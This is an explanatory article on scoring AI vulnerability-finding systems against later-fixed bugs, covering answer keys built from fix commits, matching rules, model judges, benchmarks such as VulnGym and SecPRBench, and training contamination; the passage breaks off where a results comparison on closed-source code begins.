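# Scoring AI vulnerability finding against bugs that were later fixed

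## How a fixed vulnerability becomes a test case

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that can make its security fail, whether someone triggers it deliberately or by accident. When the developers of an open-source program learn of one, they usually fix the code, publish the change, and issue a notice telling users to update. Researchers can reuse these fixes to test how well an AI system finds vulnerabilities. They give the system a copy of the program from just before the fix, without showing it the fix, and check whether it reports the flaw that the developers later removed.

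A repository stores a project's code together with its history. Each recorded change is a commit, and the commit just before it is its parent. The fix commit is the one that removed a vulnerability. A snapshot is a copy of the repository at one commit, here one that still contains a bug that developers fixed later, and a patched snapshot is a copy that includes the fix. An advisory is a public notice that describes the vulnerability. It often links to the fix commit and often carries a CVE number, such as CVE-2009-3243, which identifies the vulnerability in a public database called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

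A finding is a vulnerability report produced by the system under test. The evaluator scores findings against an answer key, the list of vulnerabilities already known to be in the snapshot, which papers also call the ground truth or the reference set. A finding is matched if the scoring rule credits it to an entry in the key, and unmatched otherwise. A language model also has a training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, its training data contains little or nothing. The model may have seen any fix released before that date.

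### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose the answer key for a snapshot lists 10 vulnerabilities. A system returns 20 findings, and 6 of them match, each to a different entry. The 6 matched findings are true positives. The 14 unmatched findings are false positives, and the 4 entries that the system missed are false negatives. Three scores follow:

- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 6/10 = 60%
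- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 6/20 = 30%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 40%

Recall is the share of the known bugs that the system found, and precision is the share of its findings that were correct. F1 is an average of the two that stays close to the lower one. A system that flagged every line would have a recall of 100% and a precision near zero. The ordinary average of those is about 50%, but the F1 is near zero.

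All three numbers depend on the answer key, so *measured* recall and *measured* precision are safer terms. Some of the 14 unmatched findings may describe real bugs that nobody has listed, but the formula still counts them as errors.

### From advisory to snapshot

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) plainly describes how to build test cases from fixed vulnerabilities. The researchers tested static analysers, which examine source code without running it, on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its user's own computer. An evaluator could build test cases for an AI system in the same way.

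The test cases come from all 602 advisories published for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May 2026. GitHub, which hosts the code, does not link advisories to their fix commits through its advisory interface, so the links came from OSV.dev, a second vulnerability database. For 130 advisories, no fix commit could be recovered, and these were excluded. For the rest, the code was taken from the parent of the fix commit, the version just before the fix. This is a sensible choice because the parent still contains the bug and differs from the repaired version only by the fix, though it assumes that one commit did the whole repair. Another 26 advisories were excluded because the files concerned contained no JavaScript or TypeScript for the tools to scan, which left 446 test cases.

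To run the test, the evaluator withholds the advisory and the fix, runs the system on the snapshot, and compares the findings with the answer key. Withholding the advisory and the fix is hard because both are on the public web and may be in the model's training data. Comparing the results is also hard because a finding and an advisory rarely describe a bug in the same words.

Evaluators also differ in how much of the repository they give the tools. Zhang and colleagues downloaded only the files that the fix commit modified. The whole OpenClaw repository held 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in June 2026, so their tools skipped most of the search that an auditor would have to do.

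A useful answer key also needs the bug's location in the code, and the fix commit gives only part of that. For a US government exercise, Okun, Delaitre and Black (2011), in *Report on the Third Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE 2010)*, traced each bug from its CVE entry to the project's bug tracker, then to the revision that fixed it, and from the changed lines to the code where the failure occurs. One example is CVE-2009-3243 in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Wireshark's list of names for the versions of an encryption protocol was missing one name, and the developers fixed the bug by adding it. But the failure happened far from the fix, in code that looked up the missing name and read past the end of the list. Okun and colleagues therefore tried to record three kinds of location for each vulnerability: where the developers fixed it, where the program uses the bad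 input, and the points on the path that leads there.

### VulnGym, a worked case

In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test set for coding agents, which are language models that can search files and run commands on their own. They started with 3,632 advisories that GitHub had reviewed and published between January 2025 and April 2026, covering severe vulnerabilities in 1,579 open-source repositories.

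Three filters narrowed the set of advisories. The first kept only those from November 2025 onwards, to stay past the models' training cutoff, which removed the first ten months. The second kept only repositories with more than 10,000 stars (GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow), which removed small and little-known software. The third dropped any advisory whose repository could not be located or whose vulnerable snapshot could not be reliably identified.

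The cuts left 184 advisories in 23 repositories, about 5% of the starting number. Ji and colleagues do not report how many advisories each cut removed, but Tencent Technical Engineering's *AI Era Vulnerability Benchmark Revamp* allows a rough estimate. Its figures deserve some caution because it is a company post available as a republished summary. It dates 1,488 of the advisories to 2025 and 2,144 to the first four months of 2026. All of the 2026 advisories pass the date cut, so the star requirement or the lack of a traceable snapshot must have removed at least 1,960 of the 3,448 discarded advisories.

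The cuts probably also raised the share of business-logic flaws, in which the code runs as written but breaks the project's own rules about, for example, who may see which records. Tencent Technical Engineering found that these flaws made up 31% of all 3,632 advisories and about 40% of the early-2026 advisories for projects with at least 10,000 stars. Because of the cuts, a VulnGym score measures performance on recent, severe bugs in popular projects rather than on a representative sample of the advisories.

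For each snapshot Ji and colleagues then wrote down how an attacker's input reaches the bug. An entry in their answer key has three parts:

- an entry point, where outside input comes in
- a critical operation, where the vulnerability takes effect (an unsafe operation, or a place where a security check is missing)
- a trace, the ordered list of code locations that connects them

The paper's example is a flaw in Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, where user-controlled text passes through several components before the program inserts it unsafely into a web page. One advisory can have several independent routes of this kind, and each route counts as its own entry, so 184 advisories became 408 entries.

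Two reviewers checked every entry independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two reviewers' agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Entries with wrong line numbers went back for repair and a second check, and Ji and colleagues excluded those they could not tie to particular lines.

In VulnGym's main task, which Ji and colleagues call end-to-end detection, the agent receives the advisory's title and description along with the repository, unlike in the procedure that Zhang and colleagues followed. The agent is told what the bug is and has to work out where it is and how input reaches it, which is a much smaller task than finding a bug without being told about it.

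The task was still hard for the agents that Ji and colleagues tried. They sorted the entries by trace length and gave their strongest agents the hardest group, 31 advisories with traces of nine or more steps. The best pairing, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in the OpenHands agent software, found 7 of the 31 (22.58%). Several other pairings found 5. Each advisory changes the score by more than three percentage points, so the ranking is weak evidence of which agents are better. The comparison also did not include any model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. For the main task, Ji and colleagues report recall by entry and by advisory, and how closely the agent's trace resembles theirs, but they do not report precision.

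### Finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching

Finding a bug means identifying a flaw from the code alone, while reproducing one means producing an input that triggers a flaw someone has already described. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assembles 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects. Its main task is reproduction, in which the agent gets the code and a text description of a vulnerability and must write a test that triggers it.

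Scores on this task can be high. Tencent (2026) reported that its Atuin system solved 1,265 of 1,506 CyberGym tasks, or 84.0%, with one attempt at each. The same underlying model had scored 68.7% when its developer, Zhipu AI, ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both scores are for bugs that someone else had already found and written up, so the 84% is weak evidence of how many of them Atuin would have reported from the code alone. It also isn't comparable with the 23% from VulnGym, because the bugs, the models and the required output all differ.

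A crash shows that a flaw is reachable, while an exploit uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as another user's data. Patching is a different skill, because the system has to remove the flaw without breaking the program. *CyberGym-E2E*, a 2026 successor to CyberGym, covers discovery, writing a triggering test, and patching as separate parts of one cycle. A system could do well at one of these and badly at the others.

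Reproduction gives the evaluator an input to run, and if it triggers the flaw, there is little left to dispute. With a written finding, someone has to compare it with the answer key. But working demonstrations are scarce. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's data sets, cites an estimate that 78.9% of CVEs have no public demonstration of the flaw. It also describes one benchmark whose makers worked through about 2,500 sources and 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 cases that had working exploits. Evaluators who need only an advisory and a fix commit have far more bugs to choose from.

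### Forerunners and the appeal of the design

Researchers paired vulnerable programs with their repaired versions before language models existed. In 2004 Zitser, Lippmann and Leek tested static analysers on small model programs built around buffer overflows from open-source software. (A buffer overflow is a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data.) The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists those programs in its archive along with patched versions.

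NIST began its own series, the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), in 2008. Toolmakers ran their tools on open-source programs and submitted the results, and NIST's researchers reviewed a sample of the warnings. Nobody knew where all the weaknesses in those programs were, so NIST could not compute recall. Much of the older literature has the same problem. In *Benchmarking Software Vulnerability Detection Techniques*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2023) found studies in which researchers only counted the vulnerabilities a tool had found in a few real projects. Without an answer key, those researchers could not calculate precision, recall or F1.

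For the 2010 round, Okun and colleagues added pairs of releases of Wireshark, the Chrome browser and the Tomcat web server. In each pair, the older release had vulnerabilities with CVE entries, and the newer one had fixes for some or all of them. The organisers wanted many fixed bugs between the two releases but also wanted the releases to be similar, and they had to compromise because developers tend to redesign more when they fix more bugs. The two Chrome releases, at almost 4 million lines each, differ in length by 137 lines, while the Tomcat releases differ by about 16,000. Today's designs mostly avoid this problem by using a fix commit and its parent, which are a single change apart, but such a pair usually has only one known bug.

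In *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, the SATE team later listed three criteria for test cases: realistic code, enough cases for statistics, and known bug locations. Pairs drawn from CVEs met the first and third, but there were few of them because tracing each CVE to its lines of code took so much time. The team also held that such pairs could be used to calculate recall but not precision, a caution that many later users of the design have dropped. In the sixth round, which Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) date to 2018–2023, the organisers tried to address the shortage by planting bugs. NIST added its own bugs to the historical ones in Wireshark until there were 30 buffer errors and 30 pointer errors.

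The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released its CVE Benchmark in December 2020, with 218 historical vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. In *Introducing the OpenSSF CVE Benchmark*, van Schaik (2020) presented it as a response to synthetic test suites, which consist of small programs with deliberate bugs. He argued that almost any odd-looking code in such a suite is a bug, so a tool can do well by flagging whatever looks odd. Real programs contain a lot of odd-looking code that is harmless. Real bugs also tend to arise between a program and the outside libraries it depends on, and volunteers writing test code can hardly keep up with those libraries.

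The evidence mostly supports him. Nong and colleagues' survey cites work in which artificial vulnerabilities were easier to detect than real ones and the ranking of detectors reversed from one suite to another. NIST's team found that recall was generally higher on synthetic cases than on CVE cases, though one of the tools it singled out did better on the CVEs.

OpenSSF (2020) ran each tool on both the vulnerable and the patched code. It counted a false positive only if the tool still raised the alarm after the fix, which is narrower than the usual definition. The set is still in use. DeepSource, a company that sells code-review software, has scored AI tools on 165 of the OpenSSF vulnerabilities and ranked its own product first, with an F1 of 84.51%. The vendor has an interest in that result, and because the false positives behind it are alarms about patched code, the score isn't comparable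 to an F1 that counts every unmatched finding as an error.

Using fix commits also saves labour. Devign, an earlier data set, took 600 hours of manual work to label about 22,000 code samples from two projects, according to Bi and colleagues. Fix commits let researchers skip most of that work, because the developers have already judged that there was a bug and shown roughly where. Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021) automated the collection for their data set CVEfixes, whose first release covered 5,365 CVE records from 1,754 projects. The resulting labels can be wrong, though. According to Nong and colleagues, a fix commit establishes that a developer with the right to change the code changed it to address the problem, but this doesn't establish that every changed line had to do with security. Developers also tidy up and rename things in the same commit, so labelling every function it touched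 as vulnerable will include some that never were.

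## When a reported bug counts as a match

Computing recall or precision requires a rule for deciding whether a finding and an answer-key entry describe the same bug. Evaluators use quite different rules, and the choice can change a score by 20 percentage points or more.

### Levels of matching

| Level | What the finding must do | What the rule wrongly accepts | What the rule wrongly rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
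| Bug class | Name the same type of bug | A different bug of that type | The right bug under another label |
| File | Point to a file in the answer key | Any other complaint about that file | The right bug, traced to a file outside the key |
| Line | Point to the same lines | A different bug on those lines | The right bug, reported where it starts and not where it strikes |
| Root cause | Explain the same fault | A vague or partly wrong explanation, if the judge is lenient | A sound explanation that takes another route, if the judge is strict |
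| Execution | Supply an input that triggers a failure before the fix and not after it | An input that the fix disables by accident | A sound explanation without a working input |

*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example where the first three rules all fail. A function requests a block of memory and can get back a null pointer, which points to nothing. The program crashes when it uses that pointer, so the developers added a check. But the function also uses a second pointer, which can be null for an unrelated reason, and one line uses both. A finding about the second pointer has the right bug class, file and line, but it describes a different bug.

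Location rules can also be too strict. In the same example, the null pointer comes from a second file, which the fix did not touch. A system that traced the bug to that file would be correct, but it would get no credit if the answer key listed only the changed file.

File-level matching takes little effort, which probably explains why people still use it. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its tool's findings were outside the listed files, and that the tool missed only 6–8% of those files. The second figure probably understates the share of bugs the tool missed, because a file counts as covered even if the tool reported the wrong bug in it.

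Root-cause rules differ in how much of the system's explanation must match the reference. Some earlier benchmarks required the reasoning to follow the reference step by step, which rejects a system that works backwards from the crash when the reference works forwards from the input. Sun and colleagues instead list the statements and conditions necessary for the bug to occur. A finding must cite every statement and agree with every condition, in any order. *Beyond True or False* (2026) is more lenient and compares only the stated root cause, ignoring the steps that led to it. It also records the verdict and the explanation separately, so a system that calls code vulnerable for the wrong reason doesn't pass as correct.

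An input that triggers the bug is stronger evidence than any of these descriptions. Nong and colleagues point out that a test that runs shows the bad behaviour can happen in the tested environment, whereas a bug-class label shows only that someone assigned a category. The same bug may still be reachable by other routes.

### What a fix commit establishes

Rules that match bugs by location inherit any errors in the answer key's locations, which usually come from fix commits. A fix can be far from where the failure occurs, as in the Wireshark case, and the commit may also contain unrelated edits.

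Like several earlier data sets, *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) labels any function changed by a fix commit as vulnerable. To measure how often such labels are wrong, the researchers checked 50 of their own by hand, and another 50 from three older data sets combined. In these samples, 60% of the DiverseVul labels were correct, compared with 51.7% for CVEfixes, 47.8% for CrossVul and 25% for BigVul.

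The wrong labels in DiverseVul had several causes:

- In 18% of the sample, the change to the function had nothing to do with the vulnerability.
- In 12%, the developers had adjusted a harmless function to keep it consistent with the fix, for example by passing it different parameters.
- In 10%, the vulnerability was spread over several functions, so no single one contained it.

In 4% of the sample, the commit changed only the spacing in the function. BigVul scored so low partly because many of its Chromium and Android commits did not fix vulnerabilities.

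These figures come from small samples and a strict standard, under which a function that only calls a vulnerable one does not count as vulnerable. They also describe older data sets, which researchers built mainly to train classifiers on isolated functions. Newer test sets such as VulnGym have people check each location. But a finding scored against unchecked labels like these could get credit for pointing to a function whose indentation changed.

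Most fixes are small. In *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of over 6,000 reproducible bugs in C and C++ projects, 63% of fixes changed a single file, and the median fix added six lines and removed two. Large commits are less common, but each contributes many functions, so they probably cause much of the noise in function-level labels.

A small fix can still be far from the fault. Mei and colleagues compared each fix with the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. Only 53.68% of the fixes changed a function on that list. Sun and colleagues assembled the code needed to explain each of 1,000 vulnerabilities, and for 59.7% of them, the code changed by the fix was not enough. A language model did most of that assembly, so the percentage is uncertain, but both results indicate that an answer key made only of changed lines will often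 omit part of the bug.

### Fixes that did not remove the bug

The recorded fix sometimes doesn't fix the bug. Mei and colleagues took their bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to more than 1,000 open-source projects and records the inputs that cause crashes. For most projects, OSS-Fuzz reruns each crashing input on a daily build. If the input no longer causes a crash, OSS-Fuzz marks the bug as fixed and records the range of commits that should contain the fix.

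Mei and colleagues rebuilt the old versions, ran the inputs again, and found that 1,519 of 10,440 records (14.5%) were faulty. Some crashes did not happen consistently, so they were of no use as test cases. Other records had a fix outside the recorded range. In one of these, OSS-Fuzz had recorded a commit that only edited a README file as the fix for a memory error, which the developers did not fix until almost two years later. In more than 300 cases, OSS-Fuzz had marked the bug as fixed, but the input still crashed the latest version of the program.

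Errors like these can make the comparison between a snapshot and its patched version unreliable. If the supposed fix left the bug in place, a system that still reports the bug in the patched version is correct, but the evaluator will record a false alarm.

ARVO finds each bug's fix by searching the project's history for the first commit at which the crash stops. Mei and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and estimated that 89.4% of the fixes were correct. Most of the errors were changes that stopped the crash without repairing the fault, such as a different compiler setting or a change to the test program that feeds in the input. The estimate covers only bugs that also appear in a second database. These bugs have 0.83 outside dependencies on average, compared with 4.05 for ARVO as a whole, so the accuracy could be lower for more complicated projects.

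### SecPRBench

SecPRBench helps show how the matching rule affects a score, because Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded where the failed findings pointed. For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, they collected 265 real code changes that each introduced a vulnerability, from nine projects including Firefox, OpenSSL and curl. The agent gets the change, its commit message and the repository, and has to report any security problems. It gets no description of the bug, no project history and no web access.

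Here the test case is the change that created the bug, rather than the parent of the commit that fixed it. Advisories rarely name that change, so a language model traced each bug back from its fix. Yang and colleagues then checked the result, mostly by running one triggering input on three versions of the program. The failure had to be absent before the change, present after it, and absent again once they added the later fix. Automatic checks settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48. In seven of those 48, the change under review was a failed attempt to fix an existing bug.

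Each case also has a repaired version, which is the same change with the later fix included. The agent reviews this version separately and should not report the target bug in it.

The judge is a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It receives a reference explanation of the bug, the agent's findings and an excerpt of the change, and works in three steps:

1. It writes down three to six conditions that separate the target from similar bugs nearby, such as what triggers it and which check is missing.
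2. It looks for a finding that meets those conditions, and rejects any that only point to the same code or describe a neighbouring bug.
3. It confirms that the bug is still present in the code under review and that nothing there prevents it.

The third step is needed because agents often write nearly the same finding, naming the same function and bug class, for a change and its repaired companion. Comparing the text alone would not tell the two findings apart.

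Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. The table's last column gives the share of each model's misses where the model reported a bug in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge rejected the mechanism it described.

| Model | Bugs found, of 265 | Recall | Misses with the right file but another mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 61.9% |
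| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 61.5% |

The top four models are statistically tied. Together, the eight models found 242 of the bugs and missed 23. Average recall was 73.1% for memory errors and 51.5% for logic errors, and it was lower for bugs spread over many files. Results did not clearly differ between bugs fixed before and after the models' training cutoffs.

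These figures would probably be lower if the agents had to search a whole repository, because the change under review almost always includes the faulty file. The scoring also favours long reports, since one correct finding anywhere in the report counts as a match. If only the first finding counted, Grok's recall would fall to between 46% and 56%. Anthropic's Defending Code, a security-review program built around the company's models, raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points on the 260 cases it completed, but it reported 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 for Opus alone. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 sol by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

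The eight models had 779 misses in total, and 68% of them included a finding in the right file with the wrong mechanism. Counting those as found would raise average recall from 63% to about 88%. But the same file-level rule would also credit 74.9% of the reviews of repaired companions, where the bug no longer exists, so it would mostly measure whether the agent wrote something about the file.

The judge credited no finding on any repaired companion. The third step guarantees this if the judge applies it correctly, because the judge must reject any finding about a bug that is no longer there. An agent that wrongly reported the old bug as still present would get the same verdict as one that reported something else. As Yang and colleagues point out, the absence of credited findings therefore doesn't measure how often agents raise false alarms. Some indirect evidence suggests that the agents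 noticed the repairs. When an agent's only finding on the vulnerable change was correct, it reported nothing on the companion 44% of the time, compared with 16% when its only finding had been rejected.

### A near miss in curl

One of the misses, CVE-2026-3805, shows how hard the judge's decision can be. A nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, leaves a request holding a pointer to memory that belongs to its connection. This creates a use-after-free bug, in which the pointer still refers to that memory after curl has freed the connection and may already be using the memory for something else.

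All eight agents filed a finding on the right file. Four reported a leak, meaning memory that the program never frees, and the three GPT models called the line a logic error. A file-level rule would credit all eight, but a bug-class rule would reject these seven because the actual bug was a use-after-free.

GLM 5.3 came closest. It identified that the request points into memory owned by the connection, which is most of the explanation, but classified this as a leak and a possible future hazard. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, counted this as a match. Opus 5.5 did not, and Yang and colleagues reviewed the case and agreed with Opus.

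The decision is defensible but close. GLM's report would have directed a developer to the right pointer, and the developer might well have spotted the real problem. But the usual fix for a leak is to free the memory, which would not fix a pointer to memory the program has already freed.

The opposite happened with another curl bug, CVE-2026-9546, in which the program keeps using an old value after a user clears a setting. The agent's report identified the missing reset but called the result a dangling pointer and cited a different part of the code. Sonnet rejected the report because of the label and the location, and a rule requiring the bug class to match would have rejected it too. Opus accepted it because the cause was right, and the human reviewers again agreed with Opus.

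### How far to trust a model judge

The two judges, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 non-empty reports and disagreed on 67. Yang and colleagues reviewed 25 of the disagreements and agreed with Opus in 21. They also reviewed 25 randomly chosen agreements and found the judges right in all of them.

This is good evidence that the verdicts depend little on which of the two models is the judge, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct. Both judges are Anthropic models and read the same reference explanations, which a third Anthropic model mostly drafted and nobody checked in full, so the judges could make the same mistakes. The sample of 25 is also small enough that if both judges were wrong together one time in twenty, it would still contain no such errors about 28% of the time. Opus was also judging its own reports, but this seems to have mattered little, since replacing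 Sonnet with Opus as judge changed only seven of Opus's results, four up and three down.

Other studies have compared judges directly with people. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) found that its judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings. Both errors were matches that the judge rejected. A check of every match the judge accepted found one mistake, so this judge was, if anything, slightly too strict. In *DREA* (2026), the judge agreed with one annotator 96% of the time and with the other 94% of the time.

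Sun and colleagues report much less encouraging results. Their judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with people on only 66% to 78% of reports, depending on which model wrote them. They present this as a large improvement over accepting every report, which was right 35% to 58% of the time. But for Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the 35% figure, rejecting every report would have been right 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the judge.

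The judges' different tasks may explain part of the gap between these studies. Sun and colleagues' judge must check each key statement and condition against a reference that a model extracted, and in a manual check these references contained 87.8% of the key statements on average. A judge that only has to recognise the same root cause has fewer chances to go wrong. Replacing the automatic verdicts with human ones did not change the ranking of Sun and colleagues' four models, so even a poor judge may be good enough to rank systems, though its recall figures are less trustworthy.

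### Scoring by running the code

The alternative is to make the agent prove its finding. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with 40 vulnerabilities from 25 real systems. Each vulnerability had earned its discoverer a reward. In the Detect task, the agent gets a snapshot of a system without a description of any bug and must write a working exploit. The evaluator runs the exploit on that snapshot and then on patched snapshots, each with one known vulnerability repaired. If the exploit works on the original but fails on a patched snapshot, the agent has found the vulnerability repaired in that patch. An exploit also counts if it violates a general condition, for example by making the server unavailable.

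One of the systems, Lunary, let a user delete a project belonging to another organisation, because the code never checked who owned it. An exploit for this bug deletes the project on the original snapshot and fails once the ownership check is in place. Running the exploit on both versions therefore shows which bug the agent used, without a judge having to interpret the agent's wording.

Only bugs that the evaluators have added can count as matches. An exploit for an unlisted bug would work on every patched snapshot too, and would score nothing unless it also broke one of the general conditions. Adding a bug can take tens of hours of manual work, which is why there are only 40. The best agent in 2025 found five of them (12.5%) in up to three attempts, and each bug changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. The models tested then are now far out of date.

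*CyberGym-E2E* works on a larger scale, with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. Once the agent has submitted its triggering input and its patch, the evaluator runs four checks in order:

1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
2. The agent's patch stops that crash.
3. The project's own tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the original, known input.

An agent that passes the first three checks has found and repaired some bug. The fourth check, the matching rule, tests whether the listed bug's input still crashes the repaired program. GPT-5.4 passed the first three checks on 65.9% of tasks and all four on 22.2%. On about 400 of the 920 tasks, it repaired a crash it had found, but the listed bug's input still crashed the program. Claude Opus 4.6, with no limit on cost, passed the first three on 62.6% and all four on 26.2%. *CyberGym-E2E* counts a task as a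 success whether or not the agent passes the fourth check, which it uses only for diagnosis. An evaluator who scored strictly against the answer key would count GPT-5.4's 400 as misses.

The fourth check can also be wrong about what the agent found. An agent might find the listed bug but repair only one route to it, so the known input still causes a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* describes roughly similar patches that add a guard at the point of the crash but leave the fault in place, and some of these pass all four checks. Comparing the agent's patch with the developers' would not solve the problem, because many good patches repair the same root cause in a different place.

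Crashes also reveal only some kinds of bugs. *CyberGym-E2E* relies on sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it misuses memory, so it covers only memory errors in C and C++. It can't detect bugs that don't cause a crash, such as a missing permission check. BountyBench can cover such bugs, but someone has to write a test for each one. A model judge needs only a written explanation, so SecPRBench can include logic errors, which make up 86 of its 265 targets.

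Running code and using a model as a judge can make up for each other's weaknesses. SecPRBench runs code to check most of its answer key and uses a model to score the findings. *CyberGym-E2E* suggests adding a model judge to look for shallow patches that pass its tests.

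## Fixes and advisories in the training data

A matching rule can show that a finding describes the listed bug, but not how the system arrived at it. Because the bugs in these tests are public, a model may have been trained on a description of one and may repeat it instead of working the bug out from the code. Training contamination is the presence of all or part of a test's answer in a model's training data.

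For a fixed vulnerability, the answer is public in the fix commit, the advisory, write-ups such as blog posts and bug-tracker discussions, and the repaired code in later versions of the program.

Later versions of the code are easy to overlook, but they are probably the most common source of leakage. A model that remembers the repaired code could notice that the snapshot lacks a check, even if it has never read about the vulnerability. As Wu, He and colleagues explain in *BenchChecker* (2026), the people who assemble training data usually collect recent copies of repositories, which still contain old fixes unless someone has removed them.

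### Remembering a bug and recognising one

In CVE-2018-1002201, a Java library for handling zip files used file names from an archive without checking whether they led outside the target folder. Suppose two systems examine the vulnerable snapshot and submit identical reports, naming the right method and the missing check. The first reproduces what it learned from the library's advisory during training. The second had no training data about the library, but it learned from many other projects that file names in an archive need checking. Both get full marks, but only the second system's score is good evidence of how it would do on code that nobody has audited.

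Learning the general pattern from old advisories is what training is for, and human auditors do it too, so it isn't contamination. The line between learning and contamination is less clear when one project copies code from another. A model that remembers the advisory for the original could find the same bug in the copy. That would be useful to the copy's developers, but it is weak evidence that the model can find new bugs.

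*MobileCybench* (2026) scores agents by whether they trigger a vulnerability in a running application. In one case, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol got credit for triggering CVE-2023-49105, a flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud. The flaw had been public for more than two years before the model's training cutoff, so it is unclear from the result whether the agent discovered it or remembered it.

### Four premises

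The claim that contamination has inflated a score depends on four premises:

1. The fix or advisory was public before the model's training cutoff.
2. It was in the training data.
3. The model retained it.
4. What the model retained raised its score.

The first premise, that the fix or advisory was in the training data, is the easiest to check because fixes and advisories carry dates. VulnGym, for example, uses a date filter to try to make this premise false. But the dates can be misleading, because a vendor may publish a notice before the CVE entry appears, and a provider can change a model without changing its name. *MobileCybench* therefore treats such dates as a guide to interpretation and "not experimental controls".

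New repositories can also contain old code. Wu and colleagues tested three models on 580 repositories created after the models' reported cutoffs. Depending on the model, 12% to 14% of the repositories showed strong signs of having been in the training data. One was a collection of Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been online since 2018.

The second premise is harder to check because most leading developers don't publish their training data. The Stack v2, a large collection of code for training models, is public. Wu and colleagues searched it for the fixes from six sets of bug-fixing tasks and found 62% to 79% of them, depending on the set. Most of these fixes are for ordinary bugs, but there is no obvious reason why security fixes in popular projects would be much rarer in the collection.

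For models with secret training data, the researchers used an indirect test. They gave the model the beginning of a snippet that recurs within a repository and checked whether it could supply the next word. They chose words that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context, so several correct answers suggest that the model was trained on the repository. Every closed model they analysed appeared to have been trained on all the repositories in two popular task sets, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. The test doesn't show whether the training data included a particular fix, so they also checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the cutoff date.

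A model can also be trained on a fix and fail to use it, so the third premise needs its own evidence. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose fixes were probably in the training data but which all ten leading submissions failed. In 16 of them the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place, so remembering a fix may be of little use to a model that doesn't recognise where it belongs. One task, from the web framework Django, needed a one-line change to a function that returns the name of a time zone, but the agent rewrote a different function in the database code.

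SecPRBench has similar cases. The training data of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 runs through June 2026, and Yang and colleagues included no fixes made after that month. Opus still missed 69 of the 265 bugs, and Grok missed 58. Either the training data did not contain the answers for those bugs, or the models did not retain them well enough to use them.

Wu and colleagues tested the fourth premise for bug fixing by removing the tasks that were probably contaminated. The best submission using GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 22.4% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 12.9% of the remaining ones, a relative drop of 42.5%. For the best submissions using four models released between May and August 2025, the relative drop was between 5% and 10%.

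This is good evidence that the two groups of tasks differ, but weaker evidence that memory is the reason. Most of the fixes predate most of the cutoffs, so the tasks that remain are largely ones where developers later rewrote or removed the fix. Code that developers keep rewriting may be harder to repair. That would also explain the smaller drop for newer models, since stronger models lose less when tasks get harder. Wu and colleagues compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which helps, but the difficulty bands are broad.

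Korda and Evron (*OpenAnt*, 2026) give contamination as a reason not to judge their own vulnerability finder by standard benchmarks. They cite work in which pass rates on software engineering tasks were up to 4.9 times higher for leaked samples. That is the largest effect reported, but those tasks didn't involve finding vulnerabilities. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities comes from comparing open-source with closed-source code, and older with newer bugs.

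### A comparison with closed-source code

If a program's code has never been public, a model can't have read about its bugs. In 2025, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and CQSE, a German software company, used this to look for signs of contamination. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* compares five models on two sets of fixed vulnerabilities.

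The open-source set had 100 Java projects, each with one vulnerability listed as a CVE. The closed-source set had 35 vulnerabilities from Teamscale, CQSE's tool for monitoring code quality, which has more than 1.7 million lines of code. CQSE had recorded these bugs in its internal tracker, security experts had confirmed them, and CQSE's engineers had fixed them.

For each case, the model received every file that the fix changed, in full, as it was before the fix. It had to report any vulnerabilities and name the methods (Java functions) involved. A finding matched if it named at least one method that the fix changed, and every other finding counted as a false positive. This is easier than searching a repository because the model already has the right files. The matching rule is also lenient.

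All five models did worse on Teamscale:

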